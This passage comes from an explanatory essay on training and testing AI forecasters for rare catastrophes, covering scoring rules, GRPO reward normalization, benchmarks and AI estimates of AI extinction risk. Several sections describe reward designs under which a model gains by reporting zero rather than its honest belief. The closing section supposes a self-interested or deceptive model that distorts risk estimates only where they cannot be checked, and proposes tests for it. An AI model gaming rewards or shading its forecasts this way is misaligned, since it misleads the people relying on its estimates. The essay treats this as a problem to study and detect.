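The Beta(2,8) weight peaks at a threshold t of 12.5 per cent, where 1 − t = 7t and the slope is zero. Beta(1,1) has a constant weight of 1 and is equivalent to the Brier score. The Beta(2,8) weight falls below 1 at thresholds under about 1.5 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is about a fourteenth of the Brier weight. Thresholds below 1 per cent get 0.34 per cent of the total weight under Beta(2,8) and 1 per cent under the Brier score.

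Beta(2,8) is therefore a good choice for risks of around 10 per cent, but worse than the Brier score for risks of 1 in 1,000. When the true probability falls tenfold, the penalty for underestimating it by a given factor falls about a thousandfold under Beta(2,8), a hundredfold under the Brier score and tenfold under the log score.

A Beta rule can give extra weight to very low thresholds if its first parameter is below 1. Beta(0.5,0.5), for example, gives 6.4 per cent of its weight to thresholds below 1 per cent. This rule is strictly proper and its penalties are finite even for a forecast of zero, so a developer wouldn't need to clip it. Turtel and colleagues didn't test this kind of rule.

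### Two ways to clip the log score

Developers must limit the log score during training because an infinite penalty would make the updates meaningless. They can do this in two ways that sound alike but affect forecasts of rare events differently.

One reward design uses the log score but puts a floor under the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the floor is 0.1 per cent and the event happens, every forecast of 0.1 per cent or less scores ln 0.001, or −6.91. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of p still scores ln(1 − p). In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this floor in some of their experiments and proved that it makes the log score improper.

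Suppose the forecaster's belief, q, is below the floor, ε. The expected score for an honest report is

(1 − q) ln(1 − q) + q ln ε,

and for a report of zero it is just q ln ε. The first term of the honest score is negative, so zero scores better. The forecaster gets the same penalty either way if the event happens, and avoids a small one if it doesn't. Zero also beats every other report. Below the floor, lower reports always score better, and above it the expected score keeps falling as the report moves further from the belief.

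Reporting zero also earns a better expected score than an honest report when the forecaster's belief is above the floor, up to about 2.7 times the floor. With a floor of 0.1 per cent, a forecaster who believes that a risk is 0.25 per cent would still do best to report zero.

The other way is to clip the whole forecast before scoring it, as Turtel and colleagues did. A report of zero is then scored as 0.1 per cent whether or not the event happens, so the forecaster gains no advantage by reporting zero. The table gives the expected scores for a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.05 per cent.

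| Report | Floor under the actual outcome | Whole forecast clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.00345 | −0.00445 |
| 0.05 per cent | −0.00395 | −0.00445 |
| 0.1 per cent | −0.00445 | −0.00445 |
| 1 per cent | −0.01235 | −0.01235 |

Clipping the whole forecast leaves the scoring rule proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast below the limit gets the same score. If all eight forecasts in a group are below 0.1 per cent, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. Its answers in that range then depend on its earlier training and on what it learned from other questions. This is a much smaller problem than rewarding zeros, but the exact number such a model gives for a risk of 1 in 100,000 is not very reliable.

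Some developers limit the probabilities a forecaster can give. One method that Ye and colleagues used for comparison keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 5 and 95 per cent, so it can't express a risk below 1 in 20. The main experiments with their own system use the Brier score, which needs no such limit but is much less sensitive to small probabilities.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps updates similar in size across questions. This step is mostly harmless in mathematics, where the correct answer is fixed, but it can ruin forecasts of uncertain events.

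Suppose the true risk is 1 per cent and the model writes two forecasts, 0.5 and 1.5 per cent. Under the log score, the 0.5 per cent forecast scores 0.010 more if the event doesn't happen, and the 1.5 per cent forecast scores 1.10 more if it does. On average, the 1.5 per cent forecast scores slightly better. But *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two samples, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. The size of the difference no longer matters, so the 0.5 per cent forecast gets the higher reward 99 times in 100. Although the log score is proper, the model now has the same incentive that led Paul to enter zeros in the earlier tournament.

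Ye and colleagues give a formula for larger groups. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards across the model's forecasts if the event happens, and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. Developers usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which we can ignore here. For a yes-or-no question, each update then pushes the model towards a target with odds of

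(true odds) × σ₀/σ₁.

The following special case is a derivation from that formula, not a result in the paper. Suppose the model's forecasts are tightly clustered around p. A small increase in the forecast raises the score by an amount proportional to (1 − p)w(p) if the event happens, and lowers it by an amount proportional to p·w(p) if it doesn't. The ratio σ₀/σ₁ is therefore p/(1 − p), which is the current odds, and so

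target odds = true odds × current odds.

This holds for the Brier score, the log score and any other smooth strictly proper rule, because the weight function cancels out. The table shows what happens to a model whose forecasts are already correct.

| True probability and current forecast | Target after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
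| 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.0001 per cent |

The target moves with the model's forecast. If the true risk is 1 per cent and the forecast has drifted down to 0.1 per cent, the new target is about 0.001 per cent. The forecast for any event with a true probability below 50 per cent keeps falling until something stops it, such as a limit on the answers or the tiny constant. The formula assumes a large group and describes only the direction of the next update, but that direction is always wrong for rare events, and the error grows as the events get rarer.

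Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already seen this drift in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, with true probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and trained a minimal model to choose a probability from 1 to 99 per cent for each category. With the division, the model moved to 1 per cent for every category with a true probability below 50 per cent and to 99 per cent for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

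They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Two other training methods that don't divide by the spread, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

A developer who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the damage. The share of forecasts on the correct side of 50 per cent was the same with and without the division in the simulation, and differed by only one percentage point in the gene experiment. Accuracy is a useless check for rare events, because a model that always predicts "no" is almost always right.

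Ye and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on Polymarket questions that often had more than two possible answers. They trained it with two rewards, each with and without the division, and tested each of the four resulting models on 3,188 forecasts. The Brier scores below use the original scale from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Brier score, divided | Brier score, not divided | Log score, divided | Log score, not divided |
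|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 |

Part of the difference in the first row comes from formatting. The Brier-trained model gave 121 invalid answers with the division and only 3 without it, and each invalid answer got the worst possible score. The log-trained models gave similar numbers of invalid answers, 10 with the division and 13 without it, so formatting affects their comparison less. When the team compared only valid forecasts, the models trained without the division still scored significantly better. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. The division mostly hurt calibration, making the models too confident.

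With more than two possible answers, dividing by the spread can also flatten a forecast or move probability between unlikely outcomes, so it won't always lead a forecaster to understate the chance of a catastrophe. But there is no good reason to keep the division when the reward is a proper score, and Turtel and colleagues also left it out.

### Too few events to learn from

Even with a perfectly designed reward, a model has to learn from outcomes, which provide very little information about rare events. Suppose the true risk on each question is 1 per cent, the reward is the log score, and the model's forecasts are a mixture of 0.1 and 1 per cent, like Dan's and Clara's. In 100 typical questions, 99 small updates favour the lower forecast and one large update favours the higher. The large update more than offsets the small ones, but if none of the events happens during training, every update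 favours the forecast that is too low.

If each update uses 32 questions about risks of 1 per cent, 72 per cent of updates will contain no events. For risks of 0.1 per cent, 97 per cent will contain none. During these gaps the model's forecasts drift downwards. Developers often limit the size of individual updates to keep training stable, which could weaken the rare upward corrections without reducing the drift. Bereket and Leskovec found that one common limit, used in both PPO and GRPO, didn't bias their forecasts, but they didn't test it on rare events. Although strong effects were rare in their gene data, they selected equal numbers of positive and negative cases for simplicity.

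A model that has drifted too far may be unable to recover, because GRPO can reinforce only forecasts that the model writes. If all eight forecasts in a group are 0.1 per cent and a disaster happens, they all get the same bad score. Subtracting the group's average then leaves each with zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the model's forecasts is 1 per cent and the rest are 0.1 per cent. A group of eight then has a 0.8 per cent chance of including a higher forecast. If the true risk is 1 per cent, only about one question in 12,500 will have both a higher forecast and an event that rewards it.

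Choosing when to stop training can add to the problem. Developers usually save several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a separate set of questions. Ye and colleagues used 80 events for this. If 80 independent events each had a 1 per cent risk, there would be a 45 per cent chance that none happened, in which case the version with the lowest forecasts would score best.

Rewards can also discourage a model from mentioning unlikely possibilities. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions without a list of answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model names one answer and gives its confidence, c. A version of the Brier score awards 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. A model that names an answer with a 1 per cent chance of being right, and honestly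 reports that confidence, can expect only 0.0001 points, barely more than the 0 it would get for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. With this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 per cent of its attempts.

Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding one point for a correct answer, which reduced the share to about 4 per cent. Because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, it rewards the model for naming the most likely answer without rewarding exaggeration. A catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance will almost never be the most likely answer, so anyone who wants its probability has to ask about it directly.

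### Getting more signal from prices and dates

A developer can train a forecaster on estimated probabilities instead of outcomes, so that every question provides some information about the size of the risk. In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) first trained models on real outcomes, and they settled on 50 per cent for every question. Levy attributed this to the randomness of single outcomes. The training also divided rewards by their spread, which Levy later said weakened these results, though that step alone should push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent.

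Levy then rewarded models for matching Polymarket prices on its 512 most heavily traded questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hadn't been trained this way. The method is promising for ordinary questions, but it also trains models to repeat the market's mistakes. For example, a model trained on Kalshi's supervolcano contract would have learned to give an eruption before 2050 a probability of about 31.5 per cent.

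Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet system asks a model to forecast the same event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. For each date, the model searches a news archive and makes a forecast using only what was available then. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 on the original scale. Training with one date per event improved it to 0.668, and training with several improved it to 0.626. The gain from using several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed. The team found that most of the improvement came from turning the same evidence into better probabilities, and a smaller part from finding better evidence.

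Forecasting the same question on several dates doesn't add more disasters to the training data. Four forecasts about a pandemic that never happened are all scored against the same outcome. Training on several dates may teach a model to respond to warning signs, but it can't teach the model how often those signs lead to catastrophe.

### Oversampling with a correction

Another remedy is to show the model disasters more often than they happen. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a disaster. A developer could keep every disaster and one in 999 of the other cases, so that disasters make up half the training set. The model would then learn to distinguish disasters from other cases using probabilities near 50 per cent, where every scoring rule gives a reasonable signal.

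Oversampling would make the model's forecasts far too high for the real world, but the developer can correct them simply by multiplying the odds by 1/999 afterwards. A forecast of 50 per cent then becomes 0.1 per cent, 90 per cent becomes 0.9 per cent, and 10 per cent becomes 0.011 per cent. Clipping also does less harm, because a tiny real-world risk corresponds to a much larger forecast in training.

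Correcting forecasts for oversampling requires the developer to know how common disasters are, which is often what they wanted the model to estimate. If they assume one case in 1,000 but the true rate is one in 10,000, every small corrected forecast will be about ten times too high. Copying 20 historical disasters 50 times each also gives the model no new examples, and it may memorise the ones it has. Oversampling is most useful when there are plenty of real events but far more non-events, as with bank fraud or equipment failures.

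Training questions can also reveal their own answers. Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles, and more than 40 per cent of those they first selected contained the answer. Training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Questions about disasters would be especially prone to this problem, because people may write detailed questions about a small outbreak only after it has become a large one. A model could then learn to predict disasters from the style of the question instead of from signs of danger.

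### Simulated worlds and direct training

Developers could also train models in the simulated worlds that Karger and colleagues propose for human forecasters, because they can reward each forecast against a known frequency instead of a single outcome. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) already uses simulated worlds to test AI forecasters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulated tests reduce the risk that a model has already read the answers.

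One of Levy's experiments suggests how much it could help to reward models using known probabilities instead of random outcomes. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and rewarded a model for getting close to the correct number. For a second model, Levy treated each answer as a percentage, used it as the chance of drawing a yes rather than a no, and based the reward on the result of the draw. After 512 problems, the first model got about 75 per cent of answers right and the second about 65 per cent. A third model, rewarded only for using the correct format, got about 67.5 per cent right, more than the second model, even though it had no feedback on whether its answers were correct.

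The gap probably overstates the benefit of known frequencies, because dividing rewards by their spread distorts them only when outcomes are random. But the experiment used probabilities between 25 and 75 per cent, and the benefit should be much larger at 0.1 per cent, where the event doesn't happen in about 999 cases out of 1,000.

A developer who trains models on simulated catastrophes still has to choose a reward that is sensitive to small probabilities, and the models, like people, may just learn the assumptions of whoever designed the simulation. Simulations seem most useful for teaching general skills, such as combining the probabilities of several steps or converting a yearly risk into a risk per century. A developer could check whether those skills transfer by training a model on simulated epidemics and testing it on simulated power failures that someone else designed.

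Some models produce a probability directly instead of writing it in text. Their developers can calculate exactly how a small change in the forecast would affect the score, without comparing a group of attempts. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) notes that training this way has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a proper score, but without the randomness that sampled attempts add.

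Direct training would let a model recover from forecasts that are too low. If the model forecasts p and the true probability is q, the log score pushes the forecast's log odds by 1 − p when the event happens and −p when it doesn't, so the average push is q − p. A model that always answers 0.1 per cent to risks of 1 per cent still gets an average upward push of 0.009, even if it never tries a higher number. But the events are still just as rare, so the push is extremely noisy. The method also can't directly improve reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

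### Learning from severity

Smaller disasters and near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so a developer can train the model to forecast how bad an event will be. If the reward is the CRPS on the logarithm of deaths, the model could learn from these smaller events, which also helped to separate Clara from Dan.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes earlier work in which one team trained a forecasting model with an added penalty for miscalibrated forecasts of extreme values. Another team gave a neural network an extra component that fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard formula for how far values exceed a high threshold. The paper's own method scores how close an AI model comes to failing on each task, then trains the model so that a fixed formula can forecast its worst scores more accurately. Near misses in laboratories or nuclear command systems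 could be similarly useful as training data if operators recorded them consistently.

Severity rewards, like severity scores, help only if we can learn about large events from small ones. For floods and natural epidemics, they are probably the best remedy available, because we can partly check that link against real data. But if the worst outcomes have a different cause, such as a deliberate attack instead of an accident, a model could earn excellent rewards on every smaller event and still assign the worst outcomes far too low a probability.

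## How good are AI forecasters' tail estimates, and how can they be tested?

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as skilled people on ordinary questions, but nobody has shown that their estimates of rare catastrophes are equally good. The most direct evidence comes from forecasts of things that grow quickly and then stop, such as epidemics. More capable models tended to set their high-end estimates much too high in these forecasts.

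### The argument over parity with superforecasters

The strongest claims for AI forecasters come from ForecastBench, a continuous contest that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions, half about data series such as share prices or conflict counts and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these market questions, entrants see the site's recent price or crowd forecast.

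In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because the data are consistent with both equal accuracy and a modest gap. The test of Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, and the tests of the xAI and Google DeepMind systems gave 0.14 to 0.16. The comparison relies on a single set of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The institute warns that its extrapolation from those forecasts gets less reliable over time.

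Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, whereas these people worked largely alone and hardly updated. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model had seen, so the model may have been copying them.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to check how much information forecasters add to those prices. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The superforecasters had seen the prices too. On the benchmark's index, always forecasting 50 per cent scores 50, copying the market price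 scores about 71, and Cassi's system scored about 77. Copying alone would therefore give a forecaster almost four-fifths of Cassi's lead over a constant 50 per cent forecast.

Metaculus makes a fairer comparison between bots and its Pros, a group picked for strong records on the site, because both answer the same questions in the same season. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. It is negative when the Pros do better.

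| Season | Average score of the best bots against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was only 0.3 per cent, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten Pros still outranked every individual bot. The small difference also depends on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

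In September, Wilson (2026) published the spring results as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. These results superseded the evidence against parity that Good Judgment had cited in July, which was the Pros' lead "by a large margin". Good Judgment makes a more lasting objection in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, which is that Metaculus Pros are not superforecasters. It also says no leading AI company has accepted its invitation to a direct contest.

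A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus Cup standings on 20 August 2026 support his view, with AI systems in five of the top ten places, including first.

### Why these scores say little about the tail

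Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent. But the Brier score hardly penalises a forecaster for treating a small probability as zero. Suppose the less likely outcome on each of those questions has a true probability of 2 per cent, and an AI system always gives it 0. This adds 0.0004 to the system's expected Brier score on each of them, or 0.0002 averaged over all the market questions. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters was 0.0047, more than 20 times as much, so a system could make this mistake every time and still come first.

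Metaculus uses the log score, which is more sensitive, but there are too few questions. Suppose five questions out of 100 concern 1 per cent risks, and a team of bots forecasts 0.1 per cent for each. This mistake lowers the team's expected average score by 0.07 points. But there is a 95 per cent chance that none of the five events happens, and then the mistake improves the team's score.

Researchers can also learn a little from the explanations that accompany forecasts. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, gave AI agents 1,417 questions about events in late 2025 and a stored collection of older web pages to search. They also built a forecaster that was clearly more accurate than any single agent. The "pre-mortem", in which forecasters imagine that they were wrong and ask why, was among the three most prominent features in 38 per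 cent of its explanations, compared with 4 to 10 per cent for ordinary agents. Unexpected shocks were prominent in only 3 per cent of the better forecaster's explanations and under 1 per cent of the others'.

This doesn't prove that thinking about surprises made the forecaster better, because its designers had given its explanations a fixed structure. But human experts who read the best agent's failures found that it sometimes argued that the most extreme version of an outcome was unlikely, then gave too little probability to a milder version. This mistake would matter a good deal for forecasts of catastrophes. For example, when asked about a pandemic that kills 10 per cent of humanity, the agent could instead explain why a pandemic is unlikely to kill everyone.

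### When more capable models forecast worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested forecasts of whole distributions instead of single probabilities. They compared up to 30 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, ranked by an index of general ability. Each model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast for a future quantity. They scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold.

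The first test used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. AI players played the games, and the researchers stopped each game at a certain turn and converted the position into a written report. The models then forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury, population and territory at seven later points. The games were new, so the models could not have seen the answers beforehand.

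More capable models forecast better at the nearest point, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between ability and accuracy, but tended to do worse at the furthest, where the correlation was −0.42. When the team instead asked yes-or-no questions about the same games, such as whether the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45.

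The type of question doesn't explain the reversal. The researchers also calculated the probability that each model's distribution implied for a single threshold, and computed Brier scores from those probabilities. For the four quantities that often collapse in the game, the more capable models again did better, with a correlation of +0.50. The same forecasts looked better or worse depending on whether the score covered one threshold or all of them.

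### How the 90th percentile goes wrong

The problem is mostly with the highest of the five numbers. Suppose an epidemic has reached 1,000 cases a day and is growing fast. In three months it will either have faded to 500 cases a day or grown to 50,000. One model gives 5,000 as its 90th percentile, and a more capable model, which has detected the exponential growth, gives 50,000.

The pinball loss, the usual penalty for a 90th-percentile forecast, is 0.1 times the distance between the forecast and the outcome if the outcome is lower, and 0.9 times that distance if it is higher.

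| Model's 90th percentile | Penalty if cases fall to 500 | Penalty if cases reach 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 450 | 40,500 |
| 50,000 | 4,950 | 0 |

The higher number gets the better expected score only if the epidemic has more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching 50,000. If growth usually stops, the more capable model repeatedly receives a large penalty. A yes-or-no question about whether there will be more than 1,000 cases wouldn't show this, because both models could assign the same probability.

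In the games, the correlation between ability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the nearest point to −0.57 at the furthest, again for the four quantities that often collapse. The 10th percentile hardly changed. More capable models raised the top of the range to follow the growth, but their forecasts still included collapses.

To find the cause, the team generated 50 artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. They gave each model 60 days of growth as plain numbers and had it forecast up to 210 days ahead. For comparison, they made series that grew linearly and then fell in the same way. The more capable models did worse on the epidemics but better on the linear series, so the problem requires fast growth as well as a sudden fall.

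| Data | Correlation between ability and accuracy | How the test cases came about |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy games, longest range | −0.42 | New games |
| US measles, 1928 to 1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | All usable seasons |
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 | Built so that growth stops |
| Straight-line growth | +0.61 | Built so that growth stops |
| Covid in 60 countries | −0.54 | Chosen because growth had stopped |
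| House prices in 19 US cities from 2006 | −0.67 | Chosen because growth had stopped |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | Chosen because growth had stopped |

The last column matters because a test that includes only cases where growth stopped is a version of the forecaster's dilemma. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the Covid, housing and inflation data this way, so they don't claim to know how often models would fail in real use.

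The games and the measles records are better evidence because they weren't chosen because of how they ended. But their correlations are the weakest of the negative ones. The 95 per cent confidence intervals barely exclude zero (−0.72 to −0.02 for the games and −0.69 to −0.03 for measles), so the effect is probably real but could be small.

If the models simply had trouble with diseases, more capable ones should have done worse on influenza too, but the correlations were slightly positive and not significant. Even the most explosive flu epidemics in the data overshot much less than the worst measles outbreaks. One of the two flu tests included only seven models, so it could easily have missed an effect.

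Models that score higher on general ability also tend to be newer and to have had different training, so a comparison across companies can't show what causes the problem. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each with and without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both the larger size and the later training made long-range epidemic forecasts worse. The later training increased the error at least tenfold on 41 per cent of the series for the smaller model and 63 per cent for the larger, so a few extreme forecasts can't explain its effect.

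### Does it help to say what the numbers are?

Most of these tests gave the models numbers without labels, whereas a government would label its data. Naming the country and the start date changed the correlation between model capability and forecast quality for Covid from −0.49 to +0.39, so the more capable models now tended to forecast better. Labels also helped with house prices and, to a smaller extent, with measles and the artificial epidemics. A general warning that the trend might not continue did not help with Covid or inflation.

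Naming the subject made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, even though the models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked about it directly. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high. More reasoning may not help either. In the games, the correlation was −0.56 among models that reasoned before answering, compared with −0.42 among all models.

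Because these errors are false alarms, a health ministry that relied on the more capable models would prepare for too many cases in most seasons. It would probably be better prepared for the worst seasons than a ministry that relied on the less capable models, because the more capable models' higher 90th percentiles came closer to the real peaks. The CRPS counts an extra 1,000 cases equally wherever they fall, so a ministry that fears full hospitals much more than unused beds might reasonably prefer the models with the worse scores.

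The study also does not test tail probabilities of 1 per cent or less, because the forecasts do not specify how probability is distributed above the 90th percentile. Two models with the same five numbers would get the same score even if one gave a 9 per cent chance to outcomes at least ten times its 90th percentile and the other gave them one chance in a million.

Merrill and colleagues recommend that benchmarks score whole distributions, or at least several high thresholds, alongside the usual yes-or-no questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add percentile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, along with a new round of superforecasters. That would be an improvement, but the questions need to go above the 90th percentile. The measles records could test the 99th percentile, which about 13 of the 1,339 state outbreaks should exceed if the forecasts are calibrated. Only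 one or two should exceed the 99.9th, and outbreaks in the same year aren't independent. Games are more promising because researchers can replay the same position 100,000 times and count how often a civilisation collapses. The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, so researchers also need to repeat it with later models.

### Testing against known tail probabilities

Researchers already know many tail probabilities on one subject, how often small language models produce particular words. Parulekar and Liu compared several ways of estimating these probabilities without running a model billions of times.

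Their own method splits the rare event into a series of likelier steps. It measures how far the target word is from being the model's top choice, rather than only whether it is the top choice. Suppose you start with 1,000 samples of the model's internal state and keep the 500 in which the target is closest to being the top choice. You copy these to get back to 1,000, shift each copy slightly at random without letting it fall below the level already reached, and again keep the best half. If the target becomes the top choice after 30 rounds, its probability is about 0.5³⁰, or a little under one in a billion.

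In the ideal case, where the samples in each round are independent, this estimate would have a typical error of about 17 per cent. Running the model on random inputs would require more than 30 billion inputs to reach the same precision. The method is much less reliable if the copies don't move around enough, or if the random shifts follow the wrong distribution. Parulekar and Liu had to assume a formula for how the internal states vary, and they traced some severe underestimates to that formula having the wrong tails.

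Two of the competing methods searched for inputs that would produce the word. For the rarest words, they often found none and estimated zero. A third method split internal states into parts and recombined them as if they were independent. It never estimated zero, but it overestimated, most of all for the rarest words. It was closer to the truth on average, though its errors varied more from word to word.

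The method that overestimated overtook splitting when α, which sets the steepness of the scoring weights, rose from 1.5 to 2. To see how this can happen, suppose one method's estimates are always three times the true value, while another's are three times the true value for half the words and a third of it for the rest. The two methods score the same when α is 1.5, but when α is 2, the first has an average loss of 0.43 and the second 0.67, even though their errors are equally large. A safety auditor might prefer the first method, but only if the people using its estimates know they run high.

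Even here, the true values are uncertain for the rarest words. They come from counts over about 4.3 billion random inputs, so a word with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times on average, and could easily appear two or six times. Less extreme probabilities are easier to check. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a few hundred samples to estimate the chance of rare outputs, down to about 1 in 10,000, and confirmed that their estimates matched counts from much larger samples.

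These methods are statistical procedures that don't draw on news, so their success doesn't show that an AI model can judge the risk of a pandemic. But the counts would be useful for testing AI forecasters. An organiser could describe a small model to an AI forecaster, give the forecaster a limited number of test runs, and ask how often some output will appear in a billion more. That would show within a day whether the forecaster can tell a probability of one in 100,000 from one in ten million, though not whether it knows anything about wars.

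### What AI models say about the risk from AI

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) is the largest collection of AI forecasts of an AI catastrophe. It reports 241 language models' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. AI researchers who had answered a similar question disagreed with one another far more than the models did.

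The agreement between models is weak evidence that the number is right, because they learned from much of the same text, including surveys and arguments about this question. No training reward has corrected their estimates either, because the question has never resolved. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates but widened their stated uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. The estimates may have changed so little because they hold up under scrutiny, or because the models start from a familiar number and then find reasons for it.

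Ten per cent is also far above the XPT superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100. Part of the gap must come from the questions' different wording, because humans could permanently lose power without dying out. To find out how much, researchers would have to ask the same forecasters both questions.

Almost no published work examines whether AI models give consistent answers about AI catastrophe when the wording or the time span changes. *Claude estimates 30-50% likelihood x-risk* (2024) provides a discouraging early anecdote. Anthropic's Claude gave the 30-50% range in one long conversation, but wouldn't give a number at all in a new session that began with an excerpt from the first.

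Such checks would cost little, and they work better on models in one way because an organiser can put each question to a model in a fresh session, whereas a person who has just said 10 per cent will remember it and adjust the next answer to fit. If a model's estimates are 10 per cent for a catastrophe at any time and 12 per cent for one by 2100, at least one is wrong. The organiser could also ask for the chance that humanity avoids the catastrophe, or for the risk as "1 in X", and repeat each version a hundred times to separate the effect of the wording from random variation. Adding a few risks with known values, such as the risk of death from lightning, would show whether changing the format shifts all of a model's small probabilities or only those about AI.

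Another worry is that a model has a stake in questions about AI risk. The 2024 post tested whether more capable models would play down the danger from AI, which might be a sign of self-interest, and reported the opposite. That is reassuring only if self-interest would lower a model's estimate. A model could also give a high estimate because its developer often warns about AI risk, or because users who ask the question seem to expect one. A deceptive model would have reason to give roughly the same estimate as other models.

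A better test would use questions whose answers will soon be known. A developer could ask a model for the chances of several hundred specific AI incidents and regulatory decisions over the next six months, along with similar questions about aviation or medicine. If the model is well calibrated on aviation but predicts AI incidents at half the rate they occur, something about the subject is distorting its answers. The test would miss a model that distorts its forecasts only when they can't soon be checked.
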